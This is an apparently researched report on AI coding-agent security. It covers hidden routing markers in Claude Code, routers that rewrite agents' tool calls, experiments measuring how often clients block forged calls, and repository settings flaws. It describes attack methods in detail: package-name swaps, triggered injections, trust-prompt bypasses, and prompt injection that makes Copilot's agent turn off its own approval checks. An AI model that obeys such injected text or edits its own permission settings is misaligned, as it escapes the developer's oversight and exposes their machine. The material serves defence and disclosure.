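| Name of the server in the base URL | Apostrophe in "Today's" |
|---|---|
| Matches neither list | Ordinary apostrophe (U+0027) |
| Matches a listed domain | Right single quotation mark (U+2019) |
| Contains a keyword | Modifier letter apostrophe (U+02BC) |
| Matches both | Modifier letter prime (U+02B9) |

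Four apostrophes and two date formats allow eight combinations, or three bits of information. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* cautions that this is only what the sentence could carry. Nobody outside Anthropic has seen what the server did with the information. The published code sorted sessions into categories. It did not assign the computer a unique identifier, copy files or give anyone remote access.

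The domain list named large Chinese companies and services that appear to resell or route access to Claude, such as `claude-opus.top` and `anyrouter.top`. Its first entry was `cn`, and because the code also matched any server name that ended in a listed domain, this entry covered every address under China's national domain, including a Chinese company's private gateway. A German company with a gateway at an unlisted address would have sent the ordinary sentence.

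Users who connected directly to Anthropic triggered nothing, even in Shanghai. Some accounts leave out this condition, which mattered most. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026), an AI incident database entry whose summary is machine-written, refers to users in China or behind Chinese proxies. *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* found no check for a VPN and no lookup of the computer's public IP address.

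The marked sentence also went to the router first, so Anthropic would receive it only if the router passed the prompt on to a Claude model without changing that line. If a developer had pointed Claude Code at DeepSeek's own model, DeepSeek would have received the mark instead. This routing suits resale detection because when a transfer station forwards a customer's request, the mark arrives under the station's own Anthropic account and could show Anthropic which accounts to investigate.

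### Who confirmed the markers, and when they began

The evidence for what the client does is strong. *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* compared published versions of the client, decoded 147 domains and 11 keywords, and reproduced the different sentences on a local machine, but did not capture live traffic. Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* reports that the security researcher Adnane Khan confirmed the behaviour in three versions. *Should Your Company Still Use Claude Code?* matched the program Thereallo examined to the official download and found Anthropic's signature valid, which rules out an altered copy.

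Antiy, a Chinese security company, reached a similar view of the code in its report *From Paper "Preannouncement" to Crossing the Line* (2026). Although the report is hostile to Anthropic's policy on China, Antiy found too little evidence to call the code spyware and preferred the term "backdoor risk". Antiy also suggests that marks like these could make a model behave differently for some users, but it draws on a laboratory experiment with specially trained models and treats any server-side effect as unproven.

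Sources differ slightly on when the markers were introduced. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* quotes Shihipar calling them "an experiment we launched in March". The comparison of versions found none in 2.1.90 and found them in 2.1.91, which The Decoder dates to 2 April and Agentpedia to about 3 April. Anthropic may have begun the project in March and shipped it a few days later, but it has not explained the gap. Agentpedia wrongly calls the March date unconfirmed, saying that no source quotes Anthropic giving it, although The Decoder quotes Shihipar doing so. Going by the release dates, the code entered the client just after the leaked version, so the thousands of people who combed through the leak had little chance of finding it.

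### Anthropic's explanation and the argument over disclosure

Shihipar said the experiment was meant to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. All three names are among the keywords in the code, which fits Shihipar's explanation. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026) suggests that a US export decision of 12 June may have prompted the experiment, but the markers had been in the client for more than two months by then.

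Shihipar said that Anthropic had since introduced stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the code, and that the next day's release would complete the removal. Version 2.1.197 followed early on 1 July, but Agentpedia notes that the public changelog does not mention the markers. Malwarebytes observed that Anthropic had still not published a detailed technical account a week after the discovery.

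Thereallo objected to the feature's secrecy, but did not call it malicious and accepted that Anthropic had reason to look for resellers. Anthropic could have sent the information in a documented field or mentioned the check in its release notes. Instead, it disguised the lists in the program and encoded the result in punctuation. Thereallo argued that a serious adversary could easily defeat the check, so it mostly caught ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate set-ups, and that the concealment made Anthropic's other privacy promises harder to believe.

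Some of the secrecy is defensible. Companies rarely publish their fraud-detection rules, because that would help people avoid them. A clearly labelled field would also have failed against the resellers it was meant to detect, since they handle the whole request and could delete it. The amount of data was also small. Agentpedia describes a Reddit discussion in which the most popular comment dismissed the matter on the grounds that ordinary software collects far more.

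Penligent distinguishes between hidden checks on a provider's servers and hidden checks in a client. Customers expect an online service to watch for fraud on its own machines, even though they can't see how it does so. Claude Code runs on the customer's machine with access to files and a shell, and a setting that Anthropic recommends for company gateways triggered the markers. An administrator who had set up a gateway to control what leaves the company would have been forwarding a signal they hadn't been told about. Penligent could not establish from Anthropic's documentation whether turning off telemetry also turned off the markers.

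*Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* proposes a compromise in which Anthropic tells customers that prompts may contain routing information but keeps the details private. Anthropic would have lost part of its advantage, because resellers would have learned that some check existed. But the check stayed secret only until one developer read the program. Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance*, reports that Alibaba banned Claude Code at work within days, citing "back-door risks".

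## What can the operator of an unvetted backend do, and do the agent's safeguards stop it?

The hidden markers in Claude Code could carry three bits of information about a session's route, whereas a router receives the whole session. Its operator also decides what the client gets back, and can therefore both read secrets and rewrite a coding agent's tool calls. Many people have ordinary reasons for using a router, but those reasons don't limit what its operator can do.

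### Reading, rewriting and the missing signature

A dishonest operator only has to search the files and command output passing through the backend for strings that look like passwords or keys, and keep a copy. This doesn't alter the traffic or leave a trace on the developer's side, so the developer notices nothing until somebody uses a stolen key.

The router can rewrite a tool call after the model produces it and before the client receives it. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., 2026) is the first systematic study of such attacks. In the simplest form, the router changes only an argument and keeps the tool's name and the format the same. For example, the model might request an installer from a project's own website, and the router substitutes an address that the attacker controls. In another variant, the router replaces the name of a software package with a similar one that the attacker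 has registered. The command still downloads from the usual public registry, so checking addresses doesn't catch the change.

The client can't detect the change because it has nothing to compare the tool call with. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a careful client would verify that the executable part of a response came from the expected model before running it, but current clients don't check. This does no harm on a direct connection, where nobody sits between the model and the client. When a router sits between them, the client will run any well-formed replacement the router sends.

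A digital signature from the provider would supply the missing check, but Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signs its tool calls. TLS can't supply it because its protection ends at the router, which may also pass requests through other routers. Crosley (2026), who goes through the full text of *Your Agent Is Mine* in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, repeats its example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao. The reseller gets its keys from a larger aggregator, which sends requests through OpenRouter to the company that runs the model. All four can read and change everything, but the developer's settings name only the reseller.

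In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. The attack works only if the model follows them, and a better-trained model may refuse. A router's operator can instead change the model's answer after the model has produced it, so training a model to resist manipulation offers little protection. Luo and colleagues compared the two attacks on ASB, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Rewriting the response misdirected the agent in 89.1 percent of tasks, compared with 42.6 percent for prompt injection. The provider's logs would show only the original, harmless response.

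An unvetted backend that runs its own model doesn't even need to rewrite anything, since it writes the tool calls in the first place.

### What 428 routers did

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify. They collected 400 free routers from public communities. According to Crosley, they opened an account with each router, connected a coding agent inside a sandbox, and gave it tasks that lead to shell commands, package installations and file changes. They ran every tool call the routers returned and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A separate analysis agent then classified the suspicious cases.

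The researchers counted a router as injecting code only if it turned a tool call into a command or dependency that an attacker controlled. To detect whether anyone was reading secrets in the traffic, they sent canary credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, through the routers. A canary credential is a monitored key that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any activity on it shows that somebody kept a copy. They also planted the private key of a wallet holding a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

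| What the router did | Paid (of 28) | Free (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The second row is included in the first. The wallet lost less than $50. Some sources report these figures differently. Fu and colleagues count 18 routers that abused credentials, apparently by adding the wallet case to the 17. Crosley first attributed the 17 to the paid routers but later corrected himself.

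The two conditional routers matter more than their number suggests, because tests can miss them. One began to inject code only after 50 requests. The other acted only on projects written in Rust or Go, and only when the session seemed to be in "YOLO mode", developers' name for letting the client run every tool call without asking. A company that tried the first router with ten requests would have found nothing wrong. A coding agent can send 50 requests in a single long task, so the attack could still have begun on the first day of real work. Audits that check which model is answering would probably have missed both routers, because their test questions don't normally lead to tool calls.

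One paid router in 28 is 3.6 percent, but the sample is so small that the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 18 percent. For the free routers, 8 in 400 is 2 percent, with an interval of about 0.9 to 3.9 percent. The paid interval contains the entire free one, so these figures are not evidence that paying makes a router safer or more dangerous.

The zeros in the paid column are weak evidence too. If paid routers used stolen credentials at the same rate as the free ones, 17 in 400, a sample of 28 would still include none that did about 30 percent of the time.

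Even these intervals assume that the 428 routers are independent draws from some market, which is doubtful. Most came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Two open-source templates, sub2api and new-api, dominated the free set, and routers that share an operator or a supplier further along the chain would tend to misbehave together. The study left out enterprise and invitation-only routers, and it mentions OpenRouter and LiteLLM as background but didn't test them. It also counted routers rather than customers, so it doesn't show what share of developers has used a malicious one.

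Within the sample, the counts are more likely too low than too high. A router might have had a trigger that the tests never set off. The tests would also have missed an operator who copied the planted AWS key but hadn't yet used it, or who collected source code and ignored the keys.

### Leaked keys and decoy relays

A router with an honest operator can still pass its traffic to somebody else. Liu and colleagues ran two further studies of how this happens.

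In the first, the researchers deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators use. Other people then used the key to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4, and the traffic included more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers couldn't always tell whether the person who picked up the key was a router operator, someone further along a chain of relays, or someone unrelated. Whoever used the key was sending code through an account whose owner they didn't know.

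In the second study, the researchers set up decoy relays with weak passwords or known vulnerabilities on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Some were probably routine scanning. But operators also built the decoys into working routes, which brought in real developers' sessions. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, and 99 credentials passed through them in readable form.

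The researchers could have injected a command into any of the 440 sessions. In 401 of them (91 percent), users had turned off the approval prompt that might have stopped a malicious tool call, so a plain rewritten command would have been enough. According to Crosley, the researchers stored only aggregate data and scrambled identifiers. The 91 percent is not an estimate for developers in general, since people whose traffic ends up on a badly secured relay may be less careful than most, but they are also the people most exposed to a hostile router.

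### Three defences on the developer's machine

Liu and colleagues next built a research proxy that carries out the attacks, and connected four clients to it: OpenClaw, OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code. Each client made 1,000 requests for each type of attack. None checked whether the response was the provider's own. The rewritten tool calls were valid in form in all ordinary injections and in 99.6 percent of the package swaps. This shows only that the clients could parse the forged calls. A permission prompt or a sandbox might still have stopped the command.

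The researchers then tested three defences that a developer can use without the provider's help. Crosley gives the results, all of which come from artificial test data:

- **A policy gate.** It blocks shell commands that download from domains outside an approved list or install packages outside another list. It stopped all 500 ordinary injections and all 500 package swaps, and wrongly blocked 1 percent of 1,000 harmless commands.
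- **Anomaly screening.** It scores each tool call for suspicious features. It flagged 89 percent of ordinary injections but only about half of the package swaps and of the conditional attacks, with false alarms on 6.7 percent of harmless calls.
- **A transparency log.** It records each request and response with the router's address, at about 1.26 KB per entry. It stops nothing, but after an incident it shows which sessions went through the router.

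The gate had a perfect score until the researchers simulated an attacker who knew about it and stayed within the approved lists. It then missed every attack. They still consider it the strongest defence available today, as a coarse filter. Crosley noticed that the paper describes the gate inconsistently, in one place as checking only domains and in another as also checking packages. The package list is essential because the package swap is designed to get past a check on domains.

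Screening caught 43.5 percent of ordinary injections and almost none of the package swaps when its false-alarm rate was limited to 1 percent. A developer whose agent runs hundreds of commands a day would be unlikely to tolerate a much higher rate.

In Claude Code, a team can build such a gate as a hook that runs before each tool call. Crosley warns that if the hook crashes or takes too long, Claude Code continues with its normal permission check instead of blocking the call. In a session that approves everything automatically, the command then runs.

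### Does the agent block a rewritten tool call?

Fu and colleagues studied what happens after a forged tool call reaches the client, which the router count doesn't measure. They recorded an ordinary run of a coding agent, then replayed the model's responses to the agent with just one changed. Because everything else stayed fixed, they could attribute any difference in the agent's actions to the forged response.

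They forged the responses at four levels, each harder to notice than the one before:

1. The router discards the model's response and sends only the malicious tool call.
2. The router keeps the response and adds a malicious call at the end. The original work still happens, and the explanation on the screen describes that work and omits the addition.
3. The router inserts the malicious call and has a language model rewrite the explanation to match it.
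4. The router generates a new response word by word. It blends what the model would normally write with what it would write if someone had told it to include the malicious call, which leaves no visible join between the two.

The fourth level needs the model's probabilities for each next word, so it is most practical for an operator who runs the model itself.

The team wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 in each of four categories: running malicious code, adding bugs, stealing private data and tampering with dependencies. Of these, 277 were shell commands, 74 created a file and 49 edited one. They injected one call per run and used each call in three tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software problems from GitHub, for a total of 1,200 runs per configuration.

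Their main measure is the defence success rate:

defence success rate = malicious calls denied ÷ all malicious calls

The rate was 0 percent for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode at all four levels. In one run, the agent was supposed to fix a false warning in SQLFluff, a tool that checks database code. It made a plan and read the relevant files. On the fourth turn, the forged response told it to download a script from the internet and run it, which had nothing to do with the task. The client did both without triggering any review.

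These runs used the clients' most permissive settings, where a low score is unsurprising because the developer has told the client not to ask for approval. Fu and colleagues also tested Claude Code's Plan, Accept edits and auto modes, Cursor's automatic review, and the more restricted modes of Codex and OpenCode. The defence success rate was also 0 percent in each of these modes.

They explain why for two kinds of mode. Claude Code's Plan mode instructs the model not to change anything, but a router's forged call doesn't come from the model, and the client ran it. Modes with automatic review have the same weakness as auto mode, described earlier, because the verdict comes back through the same router as the tool call.

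The zero for Accept edits is harder to understand because that mode still asks permission before most shell commands, which made up more than two thirds of the samples. Fu and colleagues don't explain who or what answered those requests. Until someone does, this result deserves less weight than the other zeros.

The measure is also narrow because it counts only calls that the client denied before running them. A sandbox that lets a command start and then cuts off its network access doesn't count as blocking it, so some attacks could have failed even where the measured block rate was zero percent.

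Changing the model made no difference to the blocking either. With Claude Code as the client, the blocking rate was 0 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus. This follows from the set-up, since the forgery happens after the model has finished. The injections also disturbed the work very little, which is more worrying for developers. The share of tasks completed fell by 0.91 percentage points with the two DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 points with the other two. A developer who checked only whether the bug was fixed would usually have seen nothing wrong.

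### How much an allowlist or a second model helps

Fu and colleagues also added two defences to Claude Code. The first was an allowlist, a list of approved network domains and package names, much like Liu and colleagues' gate. The second was a separate language model that reviewed tool calls before they ran. For these tests they needed a measure of the cost to ordinary work, the wrong-block ratio:

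wrong-block ratio = harmless calls denied ÷ all calls denied

At the first level of injection, the allowlist denied 419 of the 1,200 malicious calls, a defence success rate of 34.9 percent. It also denied 231 harmless calls, so its wrong-block ratio, the share of its 650 denials that hit harmless calls, was 35.5 percent.

The table shows the results at all four levels. The ranges cover the four models that served as reviewers.

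| Level of injection | Allowlist: attacks denied | Allowlist: wrong-block ratio | Model review: attacks denied | Model review: wrong-block ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replace the response | 34.9% | 35.5% | 49.9–64.4% | 9.0–41.0% |
| 2. Add a call | 44.1% | 29.7% | 40.3–51.1% | 13.9–49.2% |
| 3. Add a call and rewrite the text | 31.1% | 43.9% | 41.5–51.8% | 12.9–53.2% |
| 4. Regenerate the response | 30.8% | 43.8% | 39.1–50.8% | 14.3–51.7% |

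The wrong-block ratio is the share of denials that were mistaken, not the share of harmless calls that the allowlist would deny. It also depends on how common attacks are. Every run in this experiment contained an attack, but a session through an honest router contains none, so every denial there would be a mistake and the same allowlist would have a ratio of 100 percent. The number of interruptions is a better measure of whether a team could tolerate the defence. The experiment had 231 wrong denials in 1,200 runs, or about one for every five runs.

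Liu and colleagues' gate stopped every attack in its basic test, while the similar allowlist that Fu and colleagues tested stopped about a third. The two tests used different attacks. Liu and colleagues used forged downloads and package installations, which their gate checks. Fu and colleagues also included malicious edits and buggy code, which may not mention a domain or package. An allowlist can therefore work well against the attacks it covers and still miss most of what a router could do.

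Model review did better on the whole, but the reviewers had the advantage of connecting directly to their providers, bypassing the hostile router. A company that uses a router to manage its budget could copy this arrangement. It is much less useful to someone who buys from a reseller because the provider doesn't serve their country. Anyone who can reach a provider directly for the reviews could often send the coding requests there too. The reviewers also never inspected edits to existing files, so they could not catch any of the 49 edit samples.

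Fu and colleagues ran each pairing of task and malicious call only once. This hardly matters for the zeros, because a client that never checks where a tool call came from won't start on a second attempt. It matters more for the percentages in the table. The allowlist follows fixed rules, yet it denied 529 attacks at the second level and 369 at the fourth, from the same 400 samples, and the researchers don't explain the difference. Gaps of a few points between reviewers may mean very little. The study also used only three tasks, and its balanced mix of attacks doesn't show which ones real operators prefer.

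The most important gap is that Fu and colleagues excluded the mode in which the developer approves each action, since they wanted to measure automated behaviour. An attentive developer would surely refuse some of these commands, and the SQLFluff download looks easy to catch, so the findings don't show that all safeguards fail. But Claude Code no longer starts new interactive sessions in the approval mode, and almost all the sessions on Liu and colleagues' decoys had approvals switched off.

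A person would also struggle to notice a subtler forgery, in which a router adds a security weakness to an otherwise correct repair. Luo and colleagues tested this with real bug fixes for Django, a framework for building websites. In 69 percent of cases, the altered code failed a hidden security check but passed the project's public tests. The developer would see a sensible change and passing tests, so an approval prompt helps only if the person reading it can spot the flaw.

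### What a signature would fix

Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their responses, much as mail servers sign email under the DKIM standard, so that the client can detect changes made on the way. The signature would cover the model's name, the tool and its arguments, the reason the response ended, and a one-time value from the client that prevents anyone from reusing an old response. The client would check all this before running anything. Because the model's name is included, the signature would also expose a router that had swapped the model.

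Luo and colleagues designed a scheme called sign-c that signs only the parts of a response the client executes, in a standard form that survives harmless reformatting. Signing the whole message would be simpler, but many honest routers reformat responses as they pass, and the slightest change would invalidate the signature. A small program on the developer's machine verifies the signature. It also requires one on every response along a given route, so a router can't avoid the check by deleting the signature.

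In its designers' own test, against their own attack, sign-c rejected every altered response and no unaltered ones, and added 0.0167 percent to the response time. The test used new-api, one of the two templates behind most of the free routers. The larger obstacle is that the provider has to add the signature, and a developer or company can't do it on the provider's behalf. Providers have so far had little pressure to add one, since customers who connect directly don't need it.

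A signature on the response would not stop a router from reading secrets either, because the request reaches the router before the provider can sign anything. Luo and colleagues offer an optional layer that encrypts message content and leaves only the routing information readable. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) instead proposes running the router inside protected hardware that can prove to the client which program is handling its data. Until such protection exists, anyone who sends a password through a router has to trust its operator with it.

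### When a respectable router turned hostile

Trusting the operator may not be enough, because attackers can compromise the software the operator runs. LiteLLM, an open-source router that many companies run themselves, has over 95 million downloads a month, according to Paganini's *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (2026). On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the versions were available from 10:39 UTC for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them.

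The added code searched the machine for cloud credentials, SSH keys (which give access to servers), database passwords and other secrets. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own but belonged to somebody else. Paganini adds that the malware could spread through a company's servers and install a permanent backdoor.

Accounts of the cause differ. Liu and colleagues blame dependency confusion, a trick that makes a computer install an attacker's package in place of the intended one, and Help Net Security repeated this in its report on their study. LiteLLM suspects that attackers used stolen credentials to take over a maintainer's PyPI account, and traces the theft to Trivy, a security scanner it ran as part of its release process. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* also describes a compromised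 maintainer account, and reports that the same group had attacked Trivy on 19 March and the security company Checkmarx on 23 March. The stolen-credentials explanation is better supported, although LiteLLM described its investigation as ongoing when it published its account.

People who installed or updated LiteLLM that day without specifying a version were at risk, including some who had never chosen LiteLLM and received it as a component of another AI tool. The official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the software with fixed versions of its components, didn't include the malicious releases. Customers of LiteLLM's cloud service were also safe.

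In both malicious versions, the attackers had altered the file that runs LiteLLM's gateway, so they could read and rewrite everything that passed through it. The published accounts describe stolen credentials but don't mention rewritten tool calls. The case therefore shows how attackers can take control of a trusted router, but it is not an example of the attack that Fu and colleagues simulated.

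LiteLLM replaced its release process and published a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March. Crosley describes a separate flaw, CVE-2026-84377, that let any user with a valid login make a company's LiteLLM router send its provider keys to an address the user chose. LiteLLM released fixes on 9 August and published the advisory on 26 August.

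## How can a settings file in a repository run commands or redirect the tool?

Opening a repository in a coding agent can be enough to connect a developer to a hostile backend, because some of the agent's settings come with the repository. The developer doesn't have to choose a router or install a tampered package.

Teams commit these settings so that everyone who clones the repository (downloads it together with its history) gets the same set-up, such as a formatting hook or a connection to a test database.

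This also gives anyone who can commit to the repository some control over every colleague's client. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point tested how much control this gives. They argue that reviewers tend to see settings as project data and read them less closely than code. An attacker could add a malicious setting to an otherwise useful pull request (a proposed change that the project's maintainers review), publish an attractive project that contains one, or use a single stolen account inside a company.

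The two researchers found three vulnerabilities in Claude Code and published all three on 25 February 2026, after Anthropic had fixed them. In the table, a CVE number identifies a vulnerability in a public catalogue. The severity scores use version 4.0 of CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10.

| What the repository could set | Report to Anthropic | Fix | Public advisory | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
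| Hooks (no CVE number) | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 29 August 2025 | 8.7, high |
| MCP servers (CVE-2025-59536) | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 3 October 2025 | 8.7, high |
| Base URL (CVE-2026-21852) | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 21 January 2026 | 5.3, medium |

### Hooks that ran after a vague question

In their first test, Donenfeld and Vanunu added a hook to `.claude/settings.json` that opened the computer's calculator when a session started. Security researchers often use the calculator as a harmless stand-in for malware, since anything that can open it could usually start another program too.

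When they started Claude Code in the folder, the trust prompt asked whether they trusted the files there and said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". Claude Code normally asked before running a shell command, so they expected it to ask about the hook too. They chose "Yes, proceed", and the calculator opened at once. Nothing on the screen showed that the repository had started a program. In a second version, the hook gave a remote attacker control of a terminal on the developer's machine.

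Anthropic conceded in its advisory, which GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) reproduces, that the warning "did not properly document" what choosing "Yes, proceed" allowed. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-37396* (2025) lists the severity as 8.7, and Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 @anthropic-ai/claude-code* lists versions before 1.0.87 as affected. Anthropic's fix was to make the warning clearer. A repository's hook could still run after the developer accepted, but the developer was more likely to know that beforehand.

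### MCP servers that started before the answer

The new warning stated that Claude Code might run commands from `.mcp.json`, the file that lists a project's MCP servers. Donenfeld and Vanunu thought the warning would deter many victims, so they looked for a way to start a server without the user's consent.

Researchers found two settings that approve MCP servers in advance. `enableAllProjectMcpServers` approves every server in the project's list, and `enabledMcpjsonServers` approves the ones it names. Teams can use them to give a new colleague the right tools without manual work. But both settings were also valid in the repository's own `.claude/settings.json`, so a repository could define a server in one file and approve it in another.

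When the researchers started Claude Code in such a repository, the server's program ran immediately, and the calculator opened on top of the unanswered trust prompt. Refusing the prompt at that point could not have prevented the program from running. NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes this to a bug in how Claude Code implemented the prompt and lists version 1.0.111 as the first with the fix.

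Since then, Claude Code has waited for the developer's answer before starting a project's MCP servers, but the two settings continued to work. *TrustFall*, published in May 2026 by the security company Adversa AI, reports that in version 2.1.129 a repository could still use them to approve its own servers. Once the developer accepted the general trust prompt, the servers no longer needed the developer's separate approval.

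### A base URL that gave away the API key

Donenfeld and Vanunu came across the third finding while trying to watch Claude Code's traffic. They set `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` in the project's settings file to the address of a proxy on their own machine. Several requests reached the proxy before they had answered the trust prompt. The requests contained recent commit messages and the names of files in the repository, and each had the full Anthropic API key in its header.

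An attacker could put the address of their own server in the same file. When someone cloned the repository and started Claude Code, the tool would send the key to that server before the person had decided whether to trust the folder. The attacker didn't need to have a program on the victim's machine or get the victim to click anything.

Accounts of the fix differ. Donenfeld and Vanunu say Claude Code now sends no API requests until the developer has accepted the prompt, while Adversa AI says Anthropic stopped reading the setting from project files altogether. If the first account is right, a repository can still redirect a developer who accepts. MITRE's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026), the official record, describes the problem as requests sent too early in versions before 2.0.65. Anthropic's documentation says most of a repository's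 environment variables are held back only until the developer agrees. Both fit the first account better, so a developer who has accepted the prompt in an unfamiliar project should still check where Claude Code is sending its requests.

MITRE scores this flaw much lower than the other two, on the assumption that it causes a minor loss of confidentiality and doesn't damage any other system. That score may be too low for a team that uses Workspaces, a feature of Anthropic's developer console that lets several API keys share stored files. The files belong to the workspace, not to the key that uploaded them.

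Anthropic's API refuses to return files that users have uploaded, but it allows downloads of files that Claude's code execution tool has created. Donenfeld and Vanunu used a key to ask Claude for a copy of an uploaded file, then downloaded the copy, which was identical to the original. A key stolen from one developer could therefore expose files that colleagues had uploaded with their own keys. The thief could also delete files, add false ones, fill the workspace's 100 GB of storage or run up the account's bill.

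The key doesn't give access to the colleagues' laptops or repositories. If a company uses Claude Code but keeps no files in a workspace, the main direct loss from the key would be money. In the official record, CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation on the day the advisory came out.

### Other things Claude Code did before asking

Before Claude Code shows the trust prompt, it reads settings, looks for installed tools, chooses a permission mode and checks whether it already has a record of the folder. Researchers found a way to abuse each of these steps.

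Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes the `apiKeyHelper` setting, which tells Claude Code to run a script that supplies the API key. Claude Code ran the script at startup, before the prompt, even when the setting came from the repository. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) covers a case involving Yarn, a program that installs JavaScript packages. When Claude Code checked Yarn's version number, Yarn loaded the repository's configuration, which could contain code.

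Two flaws from 2026 let a repository suppress Claude Code's trust prompt. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) explains that Claude Code read the permission mode from the repository's settings before it decided whether to show the prompt, so a repository could set a mode in which the prompt never appeared. The other flaw let a repository pass as a folder that the developer had already trusted. Git allows one project to have several working folders, and a small file records where the shared data is. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) reports that versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 relied on this file without checking it, so Claude Code skipped the prompt and ran the repository's hooks. The attacker had to know or guess the path of a trusted folder, which makes the attack harder to use on strangers. Both flaws have a severity score of 7.7.

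Adversa AI counts three patches in six months for settings that a repository should never have controlled, and argues that Anthropic fixed each reported setting without reviewing the rest. The criticism is fair for the settings, and there are more than three flaws in total. But reviewing only the settings would have missed the Yarn case and the false folder, where the harmful instruction was in another program's file.

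### Cursor, Codex and Copilot

Other companies' clients had similar flaws, so it is hard to blame the problem on one careless team at Anthropic. In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) disclosed a flaw in Cursor that they named MCPoison. Cursor asked the developer to approve a project's MCP server, but it didn't ask again if the server's command later changed. An attacker could commit a harmless entry, wait for colleagues to approve it, and then replace the command. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the severity as 7.2.

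Cursor fixed this on 29 July 2025, 13 days after the report. According to Cyber Security News, version 1.3 requires new approval for any change to the MCP configuration, even an added space. Cursor's release notes didn't mention the security fix, so users who had postponed the update had no particular reason to hurry.

Codex looks for its configuration in a folder set by the environment variable `CODEX_HOME`, and that folder is normally outside any project. Mill and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-61260 — OpenAI Codex CLI*, found that a repository could include a `.env` file that pointed this variable at a folder inside the repository. Codex then treated the attacker's configuration as the user's own and immediately started the MCP servers listed in it, without asking the user. It also didn't check again when the servers' commands changed.

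OpenAI released a fix in version 0.23.0 on 20 August 2025, 13 days after receiving the report. It stops a `.env` file from moving the configuration folder into a project. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) lists 0.23.0 itself as vulnerable, but Mill and Vanunu tested that version and found that the fix worked. INCIBE scores the flaw at 9.8, higher than any of the Claude Code findings, but it uses an older version of the scale, so the higher score doesn't show that Codex was the more dangerous tool.

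Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how text hidden in a source file or web page could lead Copilot's agent to add a line to VS Code's `settings.json` that turned off approval for all later tool calls. The line took effect immediately, so the next tool call could run a command in the terminal. The attack was possible because the agent could edit the file that configured its own permissions without the developer's approval.

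STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) scores the flaw at 7.8 and lists an official fix, but that fix may have been incomplete. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* includes a November 2025 post in which a researcher claims to have bypassed it. It also says Microsoft has since fixed the bypass as CVE-2025-64660. One post is weak evidence, but a company should install the later update anyway.

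### SymJack: approving one copy and getting another

The Copilot attack changed the settings without asking the developer. Adversa AI's *SymJack* (May 2026) showed how a repository could get the developer to approve such a change without realising it. The attack uses a symlink, a file system entry that looks like a file but points to another one.

1. An instruction file in the repository leads the model to request a shell command that copies what appears to be a video into a documentation folder.
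2. The permission prompt shows the command as written, and the developer approves it.
3. The destination is a symlink to the client's own settings. The operating system follows the link and overwrites them with the "video", which is really a settings file.
4. After the next restart, the client reads the new settings and starts the attacker's MCP server.

In the demonstration against Claude Code, the settings files were empty when the developer downloaded the repository, so a developer who read them first, as security guides recommend, would have found nothing wrong.

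Adversa AI writes that the attack needs one approval click on a laptop, but in its own account of the Claude Code version, the developer also has to accept the trust prompt, send a message, approve a second copy and restart the program. The developer could stop at any of these steps, although none of them looks suspicious.

The attack worked on Claude Code, Codex, the command-line clients for Copilot and Cursor, xAI's Grok Build, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI. Cursor still asked for approval before starting a project's MCP servers, so the researchers aimed the symlink at the user's global MCP file. All of these clients checked the text of the copy command without determining where the file would be written.

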